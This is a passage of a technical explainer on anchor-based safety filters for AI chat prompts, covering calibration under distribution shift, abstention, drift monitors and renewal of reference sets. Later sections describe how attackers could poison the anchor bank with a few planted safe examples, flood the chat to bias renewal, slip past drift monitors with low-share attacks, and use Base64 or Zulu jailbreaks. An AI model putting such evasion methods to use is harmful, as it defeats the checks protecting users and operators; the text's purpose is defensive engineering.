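When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the traffic, the accuracy of the automatic decisions fell to 75.3%. Adjusting the calibration data to the exact new proportions restored it to 93.5%, but the system then decided only 45.5% of the requests and abstained on the rest. When it had to estimate the proportions, it decided 68.7% of the requests with an accuracy of 86.7%, below the 90% target. (Weighted conformal prediction uses a related adjustment.)

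A second experiment turned some of the classifier's confident, correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. This is a form of concept shift, so neither distance nor reweighting by the inputs can correct it. At a 5% shift, new labels restored accuracy to 91.3%, and the system decided 51.7% of requests. At a 10% shift, the system could not certify any decisions and abstained on every request.

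Abstaining on every far input is correct for a certificate, but the operator still needs an action for each prompt. If no reviewer or second model is available, the system applies its default, which is usually to allow or block the prompt.

Certification can work well in content moderation when the traffic is stable. With a simple classifier of online comments and a target of 90%, the system could decide 97% of comments under one guarantee, or 85% under separate guarantees for five groups. At the same target, it could decide only 17% of an AI agent's tool calls. Each figure comes from a single model, so other moderation systems could do much better or worse.

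### Checking that the filter really abstains

A system can have a rule for difficult inputs and never apply it. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a router that decides whether an AI agent should consult a knowledge base before answering a question. The design called for ambiguous questions to go to a more careful process. The router computed a confidence for each decision, but no other part of the system read it. The router deferred none of the 30,240 scored decisions.

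This was a router, but the same fault could easily occur in a safety filter. An OOD detector might compute each prompt's distance correctly but write it to a log that nothing else uses, and the verdicts would still look normal. Counting abstentions would reveal the problem at once, because a detector that flags 1% of ordinary prompts should have produced about 300 flags in 30,240 decisions.

The count alone doesn't show whether a guard sets aside the right inputs. Another guard in the same paper matches questions to ready-made database queries and can decline if none fits. It declined 91% of the test questions that no query could answer, but 26% of the difficult questions it accepted got a wrong answer, compared with 2.6% of ordinary rephrased ones.

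The guard also got worse at declining questions as the collection of queries grew. When the collection contained at least 20 queries, including one similar to the question, the guard accepted 18.8% of the questions it should have declined. It accepted none when only one of these conditions held. A filter could degrade similarly as its operator adds anchors, so the operator should repeat the test after each large addition.

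The average error rate can hide the mistakes that matter most. After the router learned from its own past decisions, its total error rate fell from 38.2% to 23.7%. Needless searches fell by 21.6 percentage points, but failures to search when necessary rose from 0% to 7.1%. If the second mistake is more than about three times as harmful as the first, the router did more harm overall after learning. Weber and Taneja caution that the rise is smaller than the variation between identical runs, although it appeared in all six.

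For the shop, a weekly test would be enough to catch the worst faults. Someone could send the knitting pattern, a harmless Swahili question and a few new attacks through the live system, then check that each one reaches the intended model or reviewer and that the decision changes what the customer sees. The shop should also investigate a very high abstention rate, because the HoloAegis cascade that escalated 96% of XSTest was barely using its anchors.

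## Watching the traffic and renewing the reference set

A weekly test with a few prompts shows whether the filter works as designed, but not whether customers have started sending something different. To find that out, the shop has to compare its recent traffic as a whole with ordinary past traffic.

### Comparing recent traffic with a frozen sample

Leong's monitor compares a sliding window of the filter's latest scores with a frozen sample, which is separate from the reference set because it contains scores, not anchors. The gap it measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

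D = max over s of | share of recent scores ≤ s − share of reference scores ≤ s |

Suppose 95% of the reference scores are at most 0.2, but only 70% of the recent ones are. The gap at 0.2 is 0.25, and D is also 0.25 if no other score gives a larger gap. The reference sample is frozen because a sample updated with recent traffic would come to include a slow change before the gap became large.

D is above zero even when nothing has changed, because two random samples never match exactly. The monitor also checks D after every input, which makes a large value more likely to occur by chance at some point. Leong therefore runs 50 streams of harmless prompts through the monitor, records the largest D in each, and sets the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 maxima.

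Scores can hide a change in the inputs. HoloAegis can give a far prompt the same score as a near one, so a wave of Swahili questions could leave the distribution of scores as it was. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the embeddings themselves:

MMD² = average k(recent, recent) + average k(reference, reference) − 2 × average k(recent, reference)

Here k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) is a similarity that equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The first two averages leave out each embedding's comparison with itself. If ordinary prompts have an average similarity of 0.6 to one another and the recent prompts are of the same kind, MMD² is about 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. If the recent prompts are all in Swahili, with an average similarity of 0.7 to one another and 0.3 to the reference prompts, MMD² is 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.7. To set a threshold, Leong splits the reference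 embeddings at random 1,000 times and takes an MMD² value that only 5% of the splits exceed.

### How quickly the alarm goes off

Leong tested the KS monitor in 800 configurations, which combined four safety classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched abruptly to 300 shifted ones. A detection counted only if the alarm went off after the switch and stayed silent on a paired stream without a shift. The monitor succeeded in 694 configurations, or 86.8%. On average, the alarm came 39.7 inputs after the switch with a window of 100 and 45.6 inputs after it with a window of 200.

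No shift went entirely unnoticed. All 106 failures were false alarms, which went off before the switch, on the paired stream, or both. On the paired streams of 500 harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. An operator that handles 10,000 prompts a day, or 20 streams of that length, could expect roughly one false alarm every two or three days at the lower rate and two a day at the higher one.

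The delay varied a great deal:

| Mean delay in inputs | Paraphrased prompts | Singlish | Long harmless wrapper | Known jailbreaks | Automated attack suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The shortest delays are close to the minimum the method allows. If nearly every shifted prompt scores higher than nearly every reference prompt, each shifted prompt that enters a window of 100 raises D by about 0.01. Leong reports a threshold of 0.29 for one DeBERTa set-up, so it takes about 29 such prompts to trigger the alarm. When the shifted scores overlap with the reference scores, each shifted prompt raises D by less and the delay grows.

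An alarm means the scores have changed, not that the filter has become less accurate. Since the shifted prompts were mostly harmful, a filter that recognised every harmful prompt would have set off the alarm soonest. In the long-wrapper condition, the test program cut each text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless wrapper text in 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor detected this change too, but it would miss a change in the shop's rules.

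In a smaller test, MMD flagged all 120 shifted streams at the first window. This doesn't show that MMD is faster than KS, because every window in those streams contained only shifted prompts. MMD's false-alarm rate was between 0% and 10%, measured on only 30 windows per classifier.

### Mixed traffic and slow attacks

The calibration streams came from a single dataset, and real traffic is more varied. Leong built a harmless mixture of general prompts, assistant conversations, code, creative writing and multi-turn exchanges, then ran it through the DeBERTa monitor. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. When Leong recalibrated the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture, the rate fell to 2.6%.

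Unfiltered traffic would probably have caused even more alarms. Before the test, Leong removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing prompts. The shop should therefore calibrate its monitor on its own customers' prompts, collected over a period long enough to include weekends and sales.

A sudden, complete switch is also the easiest kind of shift to detect. If an attacker's prompts make up 20% of the traffic, a window of 100 inputs contains about 20 of them, so D stays near 0.20 and crosses a threshold of 0.29 only by chance. In a simulation, 20% was the smallest share that the KS monitor detected at least 80% of the time, and detection took 365 inputs on average.

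A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, suits slow attacks better. It keeps a running total of how far each score exceeds the usual level, minus a small allowance, and resets to zero whenever the total would become negative. Small excesses therefore add up even when the attacker spreads them thinly. In the same simulation, CUSUM detected a share of 4% after about 930 inputs and 12% after 88.

CUSUM's false-alarm rate barely changed in one run of the mixed-traffic experiment but rose to 100% in another. Leong has not reconciled the two results and does not claim that CUSUM works on mixed traffic. CUSUM is useful as a second monitor only if it does not raise alarms on the operator's own harmless traffic.

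Enlarging the frozen sample is a simpler improvement. With 100 reference scores, the KS monitor detected a gradual rise to 30% shifted prompts in four of ten streams. With 500, it detected the rise in all ten. A larger sample is less noisy, so the threshold dropped from 0.29 to 0.19.

### Reweighting the calibration data

After an alarm, labels for the new traffic may take days to arrive. Weighted conformal prediction is meant to keep the filter's error rate under control in the meantime by giving more weight to the old labelled examples that resemble the new traffic.

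The unweighted version, like the rule of Singh and colleagues, keeps every label that passes a test and abstains unless exactly one remains. Each calibration example gets a score of 1 minus the probability the filter gave its correct label, so a large score means a bad prediction. For a target of 90%, the threshold is roughly the score that 90% of the examples do not exceed, and a label passes if its score is at or below the threshold. When the new prompt comes from the same traffic as the examples, the correct label is kept at least 90% of the time. This share is called coverage, which here refers to labels, not the region around the anchors.

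When the traffic changes, each example x gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

If Swahili made up 1% of the calibration data and now makes up 20% of the traffic, each Swahili example gets a weight of 20, and every other example gets 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. The threshold is then the lowest score at or below which the examples carry at least 90% of the total weight.

The new prompt has a weight too. Its correct label is unknown, so the method assumes the worst case, that its score is above any threshold. Suppose there are 99 calibration examples with a weight of 1, and the new prompt has a weight of 50 because its kind is now 50 times as common as before. The new prompt holds 50/149 of the total weight, or 34%. The examples hold the other 66%, so even a threshold equal to their largest score covers less than the required 90% of the weight. No finite threshold is high enough, so the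 system keeps every label and abstains. With 99 such examples, this happens whenever the new prompt's weight is above 11.

So the method abstains automatically when the calibration data contain too few examples of the kinds of prompts now arriving. It does not replace a distance test on each prompt, because the weight measures only how common a prompt is in the new traffic relative to the old. A lone knitting pattern that is equally rare in both has a weight near 1, however far it is from every anchor. The method also assumes that the labelling rule has not changed.

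### Why the weights collapsed

Nobody knows the two densities, so the operator has to estimate their ratio. Leong trains a logistic regression to tell old embeddings from new ones and uses its odds as the weight, limited to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four classifiers (Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma), this failed on all three kinds of shift tested. Nearly every calibration example got the minimum weight of 0.1, and since equal weights change nothing, the method behaved almost as if it had no weights.

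This happens because the embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, while the regression was trained on only about 500 examples. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate two groups perfectly, even if they differ only by chance. It then gives each old example almost no chance of having come from the new traffic.

Leong checked this by randomly splitting ordinary Text-Moderation embeddings into fake "old" and "new" groups. The regression separated them with 94% accuracy on its training data, but its AUROC on unseen data was only 0.53, close to chance. Even with this random split, 30% of the weights fell to the minimum. Leong did not run this check on Llama Guard or ShieldGemma. DeBERTa has as many dimensions as Text-Moderation but did not collapse, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation.

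Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis prevented perfect separation. On the known jailbreaks, the share of correct labels kept rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, both close to the 90% target. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both models' weights collapsed at 128. Leong measured this recovery on only one kind of shift.

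The recovery may be worth less than it seems, because a system that keeps both labels always keeps the correct one. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained, so part of the improvement could come from prompts it declined to decide. The calibration examples were also all harmless, while the shifted ones were all labelled harmful. Because the labels changed as well as the inputs, even perfect weights would not have guaranteed 90%.

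The collapse was harder to notice because Leong fixes the new prompt's weight at 1, whereas the original 2019 method of Tibshirani and colleagues uses the prompt's own ratio. With 300 examples weighted at 0.1 each, a new prompt with a weight of 1 holds 1/31 of the total, or 3%, and the system keeps making decisions. Under perfect separation, the prompt's own ratio would be at the upper limit of 10, giving it 10/40 of the total, or 25%. The system would have abstained on nearly all the new traffic, and the operator would have known that something was wrong.

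### Estimating accuracy without labels

Another approach is to estimate directly how accurate the filter is on the new traffic. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, do this from the classifier's logits, the raw outputs that softmax turns into probabilities. They place learned reference points among the logits and call them anchors too, though these are not stored examples. Each point has a position a, a reach set by v, and a strength p, which is positive where the classifier tends to be right and negative where it tends to be wrong. The estimated probability that a prediction with logits z is correct is

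σ( Σ p_j × exp(−v_j² × d(z, a_j)²) )

where σ is the logistic function and d is 1 minus the cosine. The method learns the points from labelled data of the old kind, and the average of these probabilities over the new inputs is the estimated accuracy.

Far from all the points, the sum is near zero and the formula gives 50%. Liu and colleagues consider this unreliable and replace it with 1/c, where c is the number of classes. With ten classes, that lowers the estimate to 10%. A safety filter with two classes would get 50% either way.

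On two shifted versions of a collection of Amazon reviews, the estimates were off by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 2 to 6 points for methods based on the classifier's confidence. On photographs of office objects from different sources, the error was about 8 points, compared with 11 to 42. The method did worse than the best alternative on corrupted versions of one image collection, with an error of 6.6 points compared with 2.4.

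Liu and colleagues did not test a safety filter, and there are two reasons to expect worse results on one. The cosine ignores the size of the logits, so (5, −5) and (0.1, −0.1) get the same estimate, although the first means 99.995% confidence and the second 55%. Overall accuracy can also hide missed unsafe prompts when harm is rare. If 500 of 10,000 prompts are unsafe, an error of 1 point is 100 prompts, so the filter could be missing a fifth of the unsafe prompts rather than none.

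Such estimates also miss changes in the rules. They can help an operator decide how urgently to collect labels, but they can't replace them.

### The renewal procedure

Suppose the alarm goes off and the cause turns out to be the new branch in Kenya, together with a few attacks of an unfamiliar kind. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the inputs that the distance test flagged, and a smaller random sample of the rest. Without the second sample, the shop would never notice anchors that are close to the traffic but have outdated labels.
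2. Have people label the sample under the current rules, without seeing the filter's verdict.
3. Divide the labelled inputs into three parts, one for new anchors, one for calibration and one for testing. Put near-copies of a prompt in the same part, or the test will be too easy. Add anchors of both classes.
4. Recalibrate everything that depends on the anchors.
5. Test the new version on the new material and on an older test set that never changes, and compare the verdicts prompt by prompt with those of the old version.

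Without new safe anchors, the filter might block harmless Swahili questions along with the attacks. A small number of additions can be enough, as MOOD showed with 20 Swahili conversations.

Step 4 covers the distance threshold and the KS test's reference scores as well as the blocking threshold. New anchors shorten the distances of nearby prompts, so the old distance threshold no longer flags the intended 1%. They also change the scores of unchanged prompts, which can set off the KS alarm. The shop should therefore run its ordinary reference prompts through the new version and freeze those scores. It should not freeze last week's traffic, because that would add the attacks to the monitor's baseline.

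### What new anchors can achieve

Class-RAG, a 2024 design from Meta that shows a language model the stored examples nearest to each input, is an early example of a filter that can improve without retraining. Chen and colleagues trained the language model on one collection of prompts for image generators and tested it on another, I2P++. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.229 with the original library of 7,050 examples and rose to 0.791 after they added 1,691 examples from I2P++ and a third collection. They say such an update takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks.

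The first additions helped most. The figure, averaged over plain prompts and versions disguised with typos, split words and similar changes, rose from 0.235 with no additions to 0.501 with 212, 0.577 with 850 and 0.677 with all 1,691. The smaller sets were made up of central examples from clusters in the full set, so 212 random examples might have helped less.

Real additions will probably help less than these did, because these new examples came from the same collections as the test prompts. In I2P++, all the safe prompts are captions of photographs and all the unsafe ones come from elsewhere, so a filter can learn to recognise captions from its examples. Chen and colleagues also did not report whether the larger library lowered performance on the original collection, which step 5 is meant to check.

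Later systems have gone in different directions. *Case as Judge* (2026) keeps the editable store and uses it to follow changes in the rules. HoloAegis, also from 2026, does without the language model, and its results show that more anchors are not always better. Li and colleagues varied the number of cluster centres in each bank:

| AUROC | 30 anchors | 100 anchors | 300 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
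| Toxic chat messages | 0.941 | 0.953 | 0.958 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| BeaverTails | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.769 |
| HarmBench | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| HaluBench (false statements) | 0.770 | 0.789 | 0.828 |
| XSTest | 0.731 | 0.630 | 0.625 |

Ten times as many anchors made a clear improvement only on HaluBench. (The jailbreak data contained only 95 unsafe examples, so the larger banks could not actually fill up.)

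The two experiments are consistent because their anchors came from different sources. Li and colleagues summarised the same training data more and more finely, which added no new kinds of text, whereas Chen and colleagues added examples of something the library lacked. An operator should therefore judge an addition by whether it brings uncovered traffic within reach of an anchor, not by how much it enlarges the reference set.

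New unsafe examples are often scarce, but HoloAegis still worked fairly well with few of them. When toxic messages made up only 1% of the data used to build the anchors, instead of the natural 7.5%, its AUROC on toxic chat fell from 0.955 to 0.931. However, the share of safe messages it flagged at 90% recall about doubled, from 11% to 21%.

### Learning from flagged inputs automatically

An operator could skip the human steps and let the filter learn from whatever the distance test flags. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-2, a small language model, as the guard. The researchers were motivated by how badly existing guards handle prompts disguised in new ways. Llama Guard caught 72 of 100 unsafe prompts in plain English, but only 12 of the same prompts in Base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits.

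AdaptiveGuard measures the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt to the centre of the safe training prompts and to the centre of the unsafe ones. If the distance to the nearer centre is above a threshold, the prompt triggers an update by LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters without changing the original ones. In an evaluation with ten kinds of jailbreak, the distance check flagged 992 of 1,050 prompts.

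It also flagged more ordinary prompts than intended. The threshold was the 99th percentile of distances in the training data, so it should have falsely flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The reported precision of 96.8% implies about 33 false flags among 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. This is probably because the threshold came from the training data instead of separate prompts.

Yang and colleagues fed in the flagged jailbreaks one at a time, updated the model after each, and measured how many held-out jailbreaks of the same kind it blocked. That number reached its highest level after a median of two updates, with a range of 2 to 38. Base64 and translation into Zulu were among the jailbreaks the model learned most slowly. After the updates, the model's median F1 score on ordinary prompts was 85%, compared with 80% for the larger Llama Guard updated in the same way.

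But every novel prompt in the experiment was harmful, so a model that learned to block anything unfamiliar would have scored perfectly on the new attacks. The F1 score does little to rule this out. Of the 954 ordinary prompts, 640 were unsafe, so if F1 refers to the unsafe class, as is usual, a filter that blocked all 954 would have scored 80%.

The danger is clearest with Zulu. The model learned from harmful Zulu prompts, and no test included a harmless Zulu prompt. It may have learned to block the language itself, as the early HaloGuard did with Chinese. The paper doesn't mention anyone labeling the flagged prompts before the model learns from them. In the shop's traffic, many of the flagged prompts would be harmless questions in Swahili.

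### How bad additions spread

A wrong label on a stored example affects every later prompt that has that example among its nearest neighbours. Chen and colleagues tested an extreme case by reversing every label in Class-RAG's library and removing the explanations stored with the examples. The filter changed its verdict from safe to unsafe on 99.5% of the safe prompts it had judged correctly, but from unsafe to safe on only 12.3% of unsafe prompts. They attribute the difference to the language model's own safety training, which they say made it less likely to label a harmful prompt safe.

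A purely geometric filter has no such second line of defence. Under the HoloAegis formula, an attack with a cosine of 0.90 to its ten nearest unsafe anchors and 0.50 to its ten nearest safe ones scores 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40, well on the unsafe side of a threshold at 0. If someone gets two copies of the attack into the safe bank, the score becomes 0.10 − 0.08 = +0.02, and the filter passes it. The other eight safe anchors hardly count, because the formula gives most of the weight to the closest ones. Four planted anchors are enough for the filter to pass rewordings that have a cosine of 0.95 to them. Clustering gives some protection, since a few planted texts barely move the centre of a large cluster, but a tight group of them could get a centre of its own.

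An attacker can corrupt the reference set without access to the shop's database, because the renewal procedure collects unfamiliar prompts and anyone can type one into the chat. An attacker could send many harmless requests in an odd format, wait until the shop stores them as safe, and then use the format for a harmful request. Someone could also flood the chat with abuse in Swahili and get the filter to block ordinary customers who write in Swahili.

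The worst way to renew the reference set is to label new prompts with the filter's own verdicts. If the filter passes a new attack and stores it as safe, the next version of that attack will be close to a safe anchor, so each attack that gets through makes the next one easier.

Human labels break this loop, though people make mistakes too. If the shop labels 200 far prompts, 80 of them unsafe, and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, about four attacks end up in the safe bank. Two reviewers whose mistakes are independent would disagree on about 19 prompts, which a third person could settle, and would both be wrong on fewer than one. But a well-disguised attack fools both reviewers for the same reason, so the number they both get wrong will be higher.

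Some further precautions take little effort. Limiting how many anchors can come from one account or one week makes flooding harder. Removing near-copies as well as exact copies keeps a planted text from counting several times. The most useful check is probably the comparison in step 5, with a person reading every prompt whose verdict changes from unsafe to safe. Two planted anchors may leave the average recall unchanged but still show up in this comparison if the test set contains something similar.

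Keeping the anchors unchanged is also unsafe. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker can work out the positions of fixed anchors, and they leave periodic renewal to future work. An operator who renews them should record where each anchor came from, who labelled it and when. If an anchor turns out to be malicious, the operator can delete it along with everything else from the same source, and recalibrate the same day. A model fine-tuned on the same prompts has no separate entries to delete, so the operator would have to go back to an earlier version and lose whatever else the model had learned since.
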